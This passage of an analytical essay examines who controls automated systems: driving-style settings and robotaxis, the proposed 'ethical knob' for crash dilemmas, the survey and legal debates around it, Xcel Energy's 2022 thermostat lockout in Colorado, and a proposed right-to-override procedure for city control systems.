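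Driving the same routes in every profile would show how much a faster style adds to the supervising driver's work. Splitting the figures by profile would not be enough, because people may save Mad Max for empty freeways, or the most impatient owners may be the ones who use it. Tesla already has suitable routes in Amsterdam, Munich, Barcelona, Rome, Paris and Copenhagen, where its trained drivers repeatedly drove fixed courses in 2025 and counted a test as failed whenever they had to intervene. They intervened in 191 of 2,707 encounters with stop signs, or 7 percent, compared with under 1 percent at intersections generally. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. For now, the evidence on profiles is mainly anecdotal, such as owners telling Teslarati that they often take over because the car has picked the wrong speed.

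### Passengers who cannot choose

A robotaxi passenger can generally change the destination or ask the car to pull over, but cannot set its driving style. Waymo's paying members, for instance, get a faster pickup but not a faster drive. Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's carriage-like robotaxi have no human controls, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), so their passengers could not take over the driving either.

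This leaves the company responsible for the speed. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petitioner supplied three videos, which is weak evidence about a fleet of about 1,000 cars, and the agency has not decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the speeding was not the result of a driver picking the wrong profile, and a passenger who noticed it could not have switched to Sloth.

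Giving passengers Tesla's full range of driving styles would be a mistake. Someone in the back seat has even less reason than a driver to avoid the aggressive settings, because they are not supervising the car and would not expect a speeding ticket. A button for a gentler ride is much easier to defend. A passenger who gets carsick, or is going home after surgery, could ask for softer acceleration and slower corners, while the software could still brake at full force in an emergency. The delay would mostly affect the company, whose car would finish the trip a little later, and whoever was waiting for it next.

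## A proposed dial for whom the car protects in a crash

In *The Ethical Knob*, three legal scholars at the University of Bologna propose a dial that lets passengers tell a driverless car whom to protect when it cannot avoid hurting somebody (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017). A button for a gentler ride slightly delays other people, but this dial could get them killed. Nobody seems to have built one.

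At the "altruistic" end of the dial, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people, and at the "egoistic" end it does the reverse. In the middle, every life counts the same and the car takes the course that kills the fewest people. If the options would kill equal numbers, it follows a default or picks at random. Passengers could change the setting between trips, for instance when they have a child on board.

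The dial has no effect when the passengers are in no danger. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one bystander, Contissa and colleagues want it to hit the bystander.

### How the setting enters the calculation

Since a real car cannot know who will die, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial that works with probabilities. The passenger's life gets a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets $1-x$. With one passenger and one pedestrian, the car compares

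$$x \cdot p_{\text{passenger}} \quad\text{and}\quad (1-x)\cdot p_{\text{pedestrian}}$$

where $p_{\text{passenger}}$ is the chance that swerving kills the passenger and $p_{\text{pedestrian}}$ is the chance that going straight kills the pedestrian. It chooses the manoeuvre with the lower figure. If more people are at risk, it multiplies each side by their number.

In one of the paper's examples, swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 70 percent chance of killing the pedestrian.

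| Weight on the passenger | Swerving | Going straight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (impartial) | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Go straight |

The car switches manoeuvres at a weight of about 0.58. Even a modest-sounding setting of 0.6, which counts the passenger's life as one and a half times the pedestrian's, makes the car in this case take a 70 percent chance of a death instead of a 50 percent chance.

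Higher settings quickly become hard to defend. At 0.95, the car would run over and certainly kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk of death. At 0.99, a 2 percent risk would be enough. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. In practice, this would limit how far passengers could turn the dial.

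The dial also leaves open how the car should combine the risks to several people. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90 percent chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60 percent chance. A car that minimises expected deaths would go straight, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a different rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, that protects whoever would be worst off. Under this rule the car would swerve, because the highest risk to any one person would then be 60 percent instead of 90. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a person equally likely to be any of the four would have a 45 percent chance of dying if the car swerved, but 22.5 percent if it went straight. Choosing a rule is a large moral decision that someone has to make before the passenger uses the dial.

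### Moving the decision to the passenger

The proposal rests on the legal defence of necessity. In many countries, this defence can excuse a person who harms somebody else to escape a serious and present danger, if that person did not cause the danger, could not otherwise avoid it and responded in proportion. Contissa and colleagues think the defence could cover a driver who stays on course to save their own life, even if several pedestrians die.

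A programmer's own life is not at risk, and it is controversial whether the necessity defence covers people who act to save somebody else. Contissa and colleagues believe no legal system would excuse a programmer who decided in advance that a car should kill many people to save one. The dial would give the decision back to the passenger, whose own life is at stake. The passenger would then be responsible for the moral choice and could plead necessity as a driver can, while the manufacturer would have to make sure the car followed the setting.

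Passengers might still owe compensation, and insurers could charge more for selfish settings. Manufacturers would be liable if the dial allowed an illegal choice. Contissa and colleagues credit that last point to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who opposes adjustable ethics settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014).

The weak point is whether the danger is "present". Someone who sets the dial at home is in no danger at the time, and may never be. Contissa and colleagues reply that the passenger foresaw the danger and is in it when the car acts. But elsewhere they deny passengers the partial credit that a human driver may get for letting a car run on instead of steering it into someone, because the passengers chose in advance. It is hard to see why the same early choice should count as a response to an emergency in one argument and as a deliberate plan in the other.

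### The case for letting people choose

Human drivers already decide whom to protect in a crash. No official tells them which way to swerve, and they can buy a heavy car that protects them but puts whoever they hit in more danger. If a manufacturer fixes the setting, one company makes this moral choice for millions of people who disagree about it.

Jason Millar made this argument in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). He considers it paternalistic for a manufacturer to make the choice, even if it chooses what the owner would have wanted, because the owner's life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* compares the choice to a cancer patient's decision about whether to have chemotherapy, which the doctor respects.

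The parallel with patients holds for only half of the dial. A passenger travelling alone who accepts extra risk to protect strangers is a lot like a patient, since both are deciding about their own lives. A passenger who chooses a setting that favours themselves is deciding about a pedestrian, who has no say in it. Personal autonomy is therefore a good reason to let people choose settings between impartial and altruistic, but it only weakly supports allowing settings that favour the passenger. Even the altruistic half raises a problem when the car is carrying somebody else, such as the child in Contissa and colleagues' example.

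### The case for one setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave everybody worse off, including the people who chose them. Pan's *Autonomous cars* (2022), a set of slides on their paper, gives the model behind the claim. Three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars meet in a situation where the people in one of them must die.

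If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone always dies and the two in the other car survive. If each car protects its own passengers, the outcome depends on which car can choose. One person dies half the time and two die the other half, for an average of 1.5 deaths. Averaged across the three people, the chance of dying is therefore one in three under the first rule and one in two under the second.

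Pan calls one of the travellers Johanna. The table gives her chance of dying. It extends the model to cases where her setting differs from everyone else's, assuming that her setting governs whichever car she is in.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects her own car | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others choose. The same is true for each of them, so they all choose it and face a one in two risk when it could have been one in three. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller propose that the government require one setting in every car through an industry standard. Bracanović quotes their rule in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

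The argument depends heavily on everyone having the same chance of being in either car. In this model, a commuter who always drives alone would die in every such encounter under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them under selfish settings. Someone who always travels with company would never die under the mandatory rule. The rule is in the lone commuter's interest only if they don't know, or agree to ignore, how they usually travel. When each car carries one person, the rule makes no difference to the number of deaths, because one person dies either way.

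Pedestrians do not fit the prisoner's dilemma either, because a selfish setting can harm them but they cannot choose the setting. This is a reason for a mandatory rule, and arguably a better one than the dilemma, but it depends on fairness to outsiders instead of the drivers' own interests.

A government could also change the payoffs without banning anything. The insurance surcharge that Contissa and colleagues expect would make the selfish setting more expensive. The surcharge has the same fault as selling priority on a bus, because rich passengers could still afford the selfish setting.

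Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory one lets the state do the same to whoever is in the smaller group. He compares the mandatory rule to a hospital that kills a healthy patient to give five others his organs. This would save more lives, but people would soon be afraid of hospitals. He would give cars no rule for choosing between lives. But such a car must still do something when it cannot stop in time, and its usual behaviour will favour some people over others even if nobody meant it to.

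*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* defends a compromise, in which the law sets the default and users can change it within limits.

### What people say they want

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested whether people would accept cars that minimise deaths. They ran six online surveys with a total of about 1,900 American residents and paid each participant 25 cents.

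In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But approval averaged 23 percent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

The answers changed when people thought about buying the car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with another person, in some cases a relative. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it would protect them and 19 if it would sacrifice them and a family member to minimise deaths. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among programs. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy.

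Most participants did not want the law to decide whom a car protects. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a mandatory setting could increase deaths overall, if it deters people from buying cars that crash less often. This is a serious problem for Gogoll and Müller's proposal, because in their model everybody is already in a driverless car.

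These are answers to hypothetical questions from 2015, when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that opinion may change. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) criticises how people read the results. Participants who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and most cars carry one person. The reluctance was strongest for family trips, where the sacrifice is least likely to arise, because a car carrying four people would have to endanger more than four others before minimising deaths meant sacrificing its passengers.

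Later experiments partly support the moral judgement. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive in virtual reality with groups of human figures in the road. The groups varied in size and age, and participants generally spared the larger number.

However, people's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million answers about such crashes from around the world, made people choose whom to save. A much smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let participants ask for equal treatment instead, and the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from about 80 percent to 13 percent. By Hölzer's (2025) reading of the study's supplementary data, in *Enter Technico*, 81.6 percent preferred equal treatment even when one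 group was larger, and only 17.9 percent wanted the car to save more lives. A recent book had reported those two figures the other way round. If Hölzer is right, much of the apparent support for minimising deaths may come from surveys that offered no way to decline the choice.

### Germany's rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It strictly prohibited any distinction between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These last two positions are compatible if a manufacturer may lower the risk to people in general but may not choose a particular person to die to save others.

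Under another of its rules, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This seems to rule out the egoistic half of the dial, because a passenger has chosen to travel by car and a person on the pavement has not.

The commission also undermines the argument from necessity. It wrote that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Courts judge culpability afterwards, from the details of the case, and the commission did not believe anyone could turn that judgement into a general rule for a machine beforehand. A passenger setting a dial would face the same difficulty as a programmer.

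The law that followed in July 2021 is narrower. In Hölzer's summary, it sets three requirements for a driverless car's accident-avoidance system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, it must put human life above other interests, such as property. And if the only choice is which person to harm, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

A dial that favoured the young over the old would clearly break the third requirement. That requirement would also prohibit favouring passengers if being inside the car counts as a personal characteristic, but the three requirements do not specify whether it does. They also do not repeat the commission's protection for people who are not involved. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

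### What the car would have to know

Many engineers regard the debate as a distraction because such crashes are rare and a car would not have the information to apply the dial. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that these crashes are rare, but argue that some will happen with millions of cars on the road, and that programmers need a rule for them.

The objection about missing information is harder to answer. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, writes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or sex, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Estimating who would survive is harder still. In the example with the dial at 0.6, the car goes straight if it estimates the pedestrian's risk at 70 percent, but swerves if its estimate is above 75 percent. An error of a few percentage points seems very likely in the last second before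 a crash, and it can therefore matter as much as the passenger's choice.

Hölzer concludes that the car should normally brake in its lane. A United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems already comes close to this. Under the regulation, the car may swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking for both its occupants and other road users, if it will not hit anyone else, and if it does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A car that follows these rules cannot swerve into a bystander or endanger its passenger by swerving into a wall, so the dial would have no effect.

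Braking also suits carmakers, because it lets them avoid explaining whom their cars would kill. Hölzer's argument is still strong for the last second before a crash, but it is much weaker for the hours of driving before that.

### Risk in ordinary driving

When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose that in 100 million overtakes, a fleet that stays in the middle of its lane would kill six cyclists and two of its own passengers, while a fleet that moves over would kill three cyclists and four passengers.

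| Weight on passengers | Staying in the middle | Moving over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | Move over |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | Stay in the middle |

These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one Contissa and colleagues proposed. It applies even when a car is not choosing between two victims. Cyclists would die more often and the fleet's passengers less often, but nobody in any of the cars would notice that the weight had changed.

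Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl argued in 2022 that driverless cars distribute risk in this way whether or not anyone intends it, so "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the moral question. They showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked how the car should drive. Participants cared about more than avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. They gave up nothing by moving a car on a screen, so the study is no better a guide to what people would buy than Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys. But it suggests that people are less selfish about small risks than about certain death, and cars routinely deal with small risks. If so, the dilemma that Gogoll and Müller describe may be milder in ordinary traffic than in their model.

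Hölzer also warns that a system can reduce the total number of crashes while shifting risk from people in cars to people outside them. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss the shift.

*Risk imposition by artificial agents* discusses whether a machine should act on behalf of its user or of the designers and regulators who can control many machines at once. In the overtaking example, the difference between the two dial positions for one passenger on one trip is two chances in 100 million, too small for most people to bother setting a dial. A regulator looking at the whole fleet sees three dead cyclists. The regulator is therefore better placed to choose the weight, and can check the result by measuring how much room the cars leave.

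Tesla owners probably already shift some of this risk when they pick a faster driving profile. But many places require drivers to leave a minimum gap when they overtake a cyclist, which protects the cyclist no matter how much the car's owner values their own life.

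## Thermostats controlled by the electricity company

Electricity companies can limit how people set their own thermostats, for the sake of everyone else on the power grid, much as a minimum passing distance limits a car owner's choices for the sake of people outside the car. On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy raised the thermostat settings in about 22,000 Colorado homes, and the people living there could not lower them for hours.

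Those customers had joined a demand-response program, which pays people to use less electricity when it is scarce. The company sends a signal over the internet that raises each thermostat's setpoint, the temperature above which the air conditioner comes on. If a resident has chosen 72°F and the company adds 4 degrees, the air conditioner stays off until the house reaches 76°F. A well-insulated house may not get that warm before the adjustment ends. Xcel Energy's terms for Minnesota describe another method, in which the company turns the air conditioner off and on at intervals of, for example, 15 minutes.

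Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of its Colorado program, AC Rewards, by the consulting firm Guidehouse. In the summer of 2020, Xcel raised thermostat settings by 4 degrees during 15 events, each lasting four or six hours on a weekday afternoon or evening. It cooled the homes for two hours before each event. Anyone who felt too hot could put their comfort ahead of the grid by changing the temperature by hand, which took them out of the event.

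### The lock of 30 August 2022

Electricity ran short on a hot day because Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal-fired unit in Pueblo and the largest in the state, stopped working. An Xcel vice president blamed a "tube issue" and told Colorado Public Radio (2022) that the unit went down too quickly for the company to warn anyone. Xcel had adjusted customers' thermostats 35 times in the program's six years, and customers had been able to override the change every time.

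This time customers couldn't change the setting. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found a message about an "energy emergency" and a thermostat locked at 78 or 79 degrees. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that the lock lasted "for hours", and nobody seems to have published a more exact figure. According to Boston 25 News, the program had 22,000 members, so the lock affected nearly all of them, who made up less than 2 percent of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado.

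Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88 degrees. A thermostat locked at 79 should still run the air conditioner at that temperature, so either the equipment could not keep up or something else was limiting it. That could have been Saver's Switch, an older Xcel program that turns air conditioners off and on. Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley, whose house reached 80 degrees, paid $99 for a repair visit, but the technician found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but she told Denver7 that she had joined Saver's Switch a decade earlier. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said Xcel had locked his thermostat although he had never signed up for AC Rewards or received any payment.

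Xcel does not seem to have published how much electricity the lock saved. If each air conditioner drew one kilowatt less, a round number used for illustration, 22,000 homes would have saved 22 megawatts, or about 3 percent of what Comanche 3 can produce. That is a small part of the gap, but a company short of power has to combine many small savings. The last resort is to cut customers off in turn. In a later heat wave, Xcel Energy (2025) warned of such rotating outages, each lasting up to an hour.

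### What customers had agreed to

Xcel told Denver7 that people had chosen to take part, for $100 when they joined and $25 a year, and had agreed to give up some control. But the public page that Colorado Public Radio checked described the program as a way to manage demand on the hottest summer days and did not mention equipment failures. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. He took an emergency to mean a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire.

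The Minnesota terms, which Xcel filed with South Dakota's regulator in 2019, are much clearer. Customers can leave "voluntary events" at any time but cannot leave "mandatory events". Xcel may call a mandatory event only after the coordinators who oversee the grid's reliability declare a Level 2 alert, meaning that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. Xcel must notify customers by email, but not necessarily in advance. These terms did not apply in Colorado, but they are a useful model because someone outside the company has to declare the alert, and customers can check afterwards whether anyone did.

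Clear terms don't help customers much if they haven't absorbed them. Guidehouse surveyed 54 newly enrolled customers in September 2020. Only 10 percent expected events during the hours given on the website, and more than half expected a change of 2 or 3 degrees instead of 4. The survey was small, but if customers misunderstood events that happened 15 times a summer, probably few of them had thought much about one that had never happened.

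After the lock, Emmett Romine, the Xcel vice president in charge of customer programs, agreed with Denver7 that the company should communicate better, and said more events were possible if the heat continued. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reported more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year and did not mention the lock. Eight of those months came before the lock, so the figure can't show whether it discouraged people from taking part.

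By August 2026 the program's enrolment page, run by EnergyHub, included a promise that customers could "opt out of any event, any time". Xcel does not seem to have announced whether or when it gave up the power to lock thermostats. It used AC Rewards again on 7 August 2025, but its press release did not mention whether customers could override the change. Because the enrolment page is an advertisement, a customer who wants to be sure would have to read the current terms.

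### How many people leave

After three of the 2020 events, Guidehouse emailed a survey to a random sample of participants and received 220 replies. Only 97 people (44 percent) knew that there had been an event. Of those 97, 44 percent said they had opted out, or about 20 percent of all respondents.

The 20 percent figure is accurate only if nobody left without knowing about the event. But people leave by changing the temperature, so anyone who felt hot and turned the thermostat down left the event, even if they hadn't seen a message. The true rate in 2020 may therefore have been higher. It may also have been unusual, because the pandemic kept many people at home on summer afternoons. Thermostat records would be better evidence than people's memories.

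Most of those who opted out had noticed the event because the house was getting warmer, not from a notification. They therefore probably opted out partway through, and the saving would have shrunk as the afternoon went on. Some of the discomfort had causes other than the program. When Guidehouse sent the same survey on a day without an event, some of the 83 people who answered still reported a change in comfort. The evaluation gives their share as 34 percent in one place and "nearly half" in another.

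Guidehouse suggested that Xcel consider telling customers they could opt out, but "limit opt-out messaging" to keep participation steady. This might well work, but part of the saving would then depend on customers not knowing they could override Xcel's settings. Limiting the messages could also discourage people from joining. In Guidehouse's focus groups, several people became more interested in the program once they learned they could leave an event.

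### A saving the grid can count on

When Xcel Energy sought approval for the program in South Dakota, the state's regulator asked whether every customer could opt out at the same time. Xcel answered in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that they could during ordinary events, but that nobody could opt out of an event required by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the regional grid.

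An electricity company can plan for a steady opt-out rate. If 20 percent of homes opt out every time, a company that needs the savings of 22,000 homes can enrol 27,500. But people have the same reason to opt out on the same day. If half of those 27,500 homes opt out on the hottest afternoon of the year, only 13,750 remain, and the company is short by more than a third when it most needs the savings. Waymo's remote staff faced the same kind of surge during the San Francisco power cut.

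Making events easier to bear would reduce the number of people who leave. Guidehouse found that satisfaction was lowest when events fell on consecutive days, and advised Xcel to avoid this and to keep events to four hours or less. Xcel could do so by calling on only some of the participants each time. This would spread the discomfort, but the program would have to be larger because each group would supply only part of the saving. It also would not have helped much on a day when Xcel wanted to use every enrolled home.

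### People who cannot tolerate the heat

During the 2025 heat wave, Xcel asked all its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78 degrees or higher. A few hours at that temperature is unpleasant at worst for most people, but being unable to lower it is more serious for frail elderly people and those whose illness or medication makes heat dangerous, especially if the house gets hotter than the setting. The Minnesota terms contain no medical exemption from mandatory events.

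Letting everyone override their thermostats can also put sick people at risk if it leads to an outage. An outage stops oxygen machines as well as air conditioners, and it affects homes that never joined the program. If locking thermostats prevents an outage, it protects some patients but exposes others to heat. That justifies locking only the thermostats of people who can stand the heat.

Xcel already knows who some of its vulnerable customers are. Denver7 (2026) reported that the company offers up to $10,000 towards a backup battery to customers who qualify medically, partly through its Medical Certification Program. Xcel could exempt the same people from any thermostat lock, with little effect on the grid if they were a small share of participants. But a list would not include a visiting grandmother or somebody who fell ill yesterday. They would need an override that works immediately,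 with any request for proof coming later.

### Comparing the ways to limit opting out

The regulator in South Dakota also asked why Xcel Energy should pay customers who can opt out whenever they like. Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs, and could change the terms for customers who abused them or remove those customers from the program. It gave no number, so customers could not know how many opt-outs would count as abuse.

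A published limit on opting out would be fairer, but it might lead more customers to opt out on the hottest day. With 15 events a summer and three opt-outs allowed, no customer could skip more than 20 percent of events. But sensible customers would save an opt-out for the worst afternoon, and the limit would not stop them from all using it at once.

Several programs instead attach a price to leaving, usually by withholding a reward:

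- Xcel takes back its $75 joining credit from customers who quit the whole program within 12 months, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019).
- Colorado Springs Utilities pays its yearly rebate only to customers who stay in at least one full cooling event.
- In Texas, customers can leave at any time, but each event they take part in earns an entry in a $5,000 sweepstake (EnergyHub's *Power Savers Texas FAQ*).
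- Google warns owners of its Nest thermostats that they may lose some incentives if they leave repeatedly, depending on the electricity company.

These incentives give customers little reason to stay in an event on any particular afternoon. In Colorado Springs, for example, a customer who has completed one event in June can leave all the others without losing the rebate. Charging for each exit, and charging more when the shortage is worse, would discourage leaving on the days that matter most. It would also be hardest on people with little money, much as selling priority on a bus is. The typical AC Rewards household in Guidehouse's survey earned about $125,000 a year, so a charge of a few dollars might not have stopped many of them from leaving.

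| Remedy | Saving on the hottest day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent to a lock | Nearly all of it | People may agree without picturing what it is like |
| Limited number of exits | Uncertain, as many may save an exit for that day | Somebody who is ill may have none left |
| Price for leaving | Depends on the price | Richer households can ignore it |
| Medical exemption | Nearly all of it, if few people qualify | Misses people who are not on the list |

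Xcel arguably made a mistake in Colorado by selling two products as one. A company could offer them separately, paying a small amount to customers who keep the right to leave any event and more to those who accept a lock during a Level 2 alert. It would then know how many homes it could rely on, and customers would have to think about the lock before choosing it. People with medical needs could still join and keep the right to leave. The higher payment would tempt some people who need the money to accept a lock that is bad for them, so the company would still need to provide the medical override.

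A maximum indoor temperature would protect people without requiring them to prove anything. People in the focus groups wanted to know whether they could set one. In its April 2022 response to the evaluation, Xcel said it had introduced temperature thresholds but did not say what they were. If the air conditioner came back on at 80 degrees regardless of the company's signal, a badly insulated house would drop out of the event early, while a well-insulated one would stay in. The company would lose some of its saving, but it could estimate the loss beforehand from the weather and how quickly each house had warmed up in earlier events.

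An electricity company can also let customers override their thermostats in an emergency and skip only the advance notice. EnergyHub's terms for a program in Kentucky allow the company to start an emergency event without notice, but customers can still change the temperature at any time. Under those terms, Xcel could have responded just as quickly to the failure at Comanche 3. It would have lost the electricity savings from everyone who turned the thermostat back down, but Talarico could have cooled the house.

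## A proposed right for residents to override city systems

Nobody can opt out of a traffic signal the way a customer can turn the thermostat back down in one house. If the signal outside a care home keeps pedestrians waiting for a minute and a half, a resident can only complain to the city. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a formal procedure for suspending such a system and running a simpler one in its place.

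The proposal covers traffic signals, the heating and ventilation of buildings, and programs that reduce electricity use, whether the city runs them or pays a contractor to run them. Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, argues that existing rules leave a gap. The EU's AI Act requires that somebody can stop a high-risk system, but neither it nor comparable American and Canadian rules fully specify who outside the operating organisation may do so, or on what evidence.

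### Who can suspend a system

| Override | Who decides | Reason | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | An engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system itself | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service has crossed its threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community members | The harm is serious, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

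An engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The official and the board must cite a measurement that has crossed its threshold. A board hold also requires a public notice and a plan for reducing the harm.

For most people, the "right to override" is closer to a right to petition, because residents hold none of these powers individually. Any resident may file a request, but only the official or the board can grant it, and Mushkani's draft policy sets no deadline for an answer.

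The time limits prevent an emergency measure from becoming permanent by default, but they also restrict what each override is useful for. A power shortage that lasts an afternoon will probably end before a board can meet, so the 30-day hold is better suited to ongoing harms, such as long waits at a crossing. The proposal does not specify whether the board can renew a hold. If it can't, an operator who disagrees with the board can just wait for the hold to expire.

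### What triggers an override

Software tracks four measurements, which Mushkani calls monitors. The thresholds below are only illustrative, because each city would set its own.

| Monitor | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | How much worse one group fares than everyone else | A ratio of 1.2 |
| Hazard | The predicted rate of dangerous events | 0.0001 per hour, or about one every 14 months |
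| Accessibility | Time in a day when a group loses access | 30 minutes |
| Service quality | Performance against agreed standards | Set for each service |

The disparity ratio compares a designated group $g$ with the rest of the population $r$:

$$D = \frac{h_g / b_g}{h_r / b_r}$$

Here $h$ is the average harm, such as electricity that people wanted but did not get, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the amount they wanted. Suppose customers with medical needs lose 12 of the 100 megawatt-hours they want, while everyone else loses 24 of 300. The first group loses 12 percent and the others 8 percent, so the ratio is 1.5 and crosses the threshold.

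The ratio measures how unequal the harm is but not how large. If the group lost 0.2 percent of its electricity and everyone else lost 0.1 percent, the ratio would be 2 and an override would follow, although hardly anybody would notice the loss. If everyone lost half their electricity, the ratio would be only 1, so a city would need the service-quality monitor to detect the loss. It would probably also need a minimum level of harm below which the disparity monitor does not trigger an override.

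A harm that no monitor measures cannot justify a municipal pause or a board hold. If a new traffic-signal plan sent lorries past a school and the city tracked only waiting times, parents could file a request, but the board would have no threshold to cite.

### What replaces the automated controller

Engineers must test every fallback state in advance. For electricity, the fallback rotates power cuts among neighbourhoods, caps the disparity between groups, and exempts clinics and lifts. It also controls the grid with a fixed list of contingencies instead of machine learning. For occupied buildings, the fallback keeps the temperature between 20 and 24°C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. For traffic signals, it uses a fixed timing plan with a walk signal in every cycle, a red light of at most 60 seconds for pedestrians, and priority for buses on chosen routes.

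Mushkani gives the switch to the fallback as an algorithm:

1. The automated controller chooses its next action, and the software calculates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its limits, the system carries out the action and returns to the first step.
3. If any monitor is outside its limits, the software looks up which of the three overrides applies.
4. It records the evidence, notifies the people concerned and switches to the matching fallback.
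5. It starts a timer and opens a review.

These steps include no decision by a person. Taken literally, they would let software impose a 30-day hold without the board resolution that the draft policy requires. They also omit any step for a resident's request and what happens when the timer runs out.

The controller restarts with the same weights. Unless somebody changes its objective or adds a constraint during the pause, it will presumably make pedestrians wait too long again and trigger another override. The proposal comes closest to preventing this by requiring a plan for reducing harm.

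### Three simulations

Mushkani tested the idea in simulations of a power shortage, a community centre and a grid of 16 intersections.

| Simulation | Measure | Original controller | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| | Electricity cut (MWh) | 76.51 | 76.51 |
| Community centre | Hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 |
| | Energy used (kWh) | 6,920.5 | 6,997.5 |
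| Traffic signals | Median pedestrian wait (seconds) | 90.4 | 55.9 |
| | Mean vehicle delay (seconds) | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| | Mean deviation from planned bus intervals (minutes) | 1.59 | 0.87 |

In the power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs bore 65 percent of the cuts under the original controller, although the ratios imply that they accounted for only about a quarter of demand. The override reduced their cuts from 49.72 to 14.22 megawatt-hours. Mushkani held the total constant to isolate the effect on each group, so the simulation does not show that cuts can be made fairer without increasing the total. The original controller used cost weights that disadvantaged these customers, so the simulation shows that the fallback can undo a bias built into the test, but not how often real controllers have such a bias.

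A ratio of 0.69 is still unequal, because it means everyone else lost electricity at 1.45 times the protected customers' rate. If the 1.2 threshold applied in both directions, the fallback itself would trigger an override. At equal rates, the protected group would have lost about 19 megawatt-hours instead of 14. There are good reasons to favour people who depend on medical equipment, but a city that does so should say openly that it is giving them priority, instead of describing the result only as less disparity.

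In the community centre, older people stayed until 10 pm, but the heating schedule began lowering the temperature at 8 pm. When staff told the system that people were still there, it kept the building warm, using only 1.1 percent more energy. A caretaker could have achieved the same result by correcting the schedule. The staff supplied a fact, as a remote assistant does when telling a robotaxi which lane the cones close. An override would be more useful on an evening when an event unexpectedly ran late.

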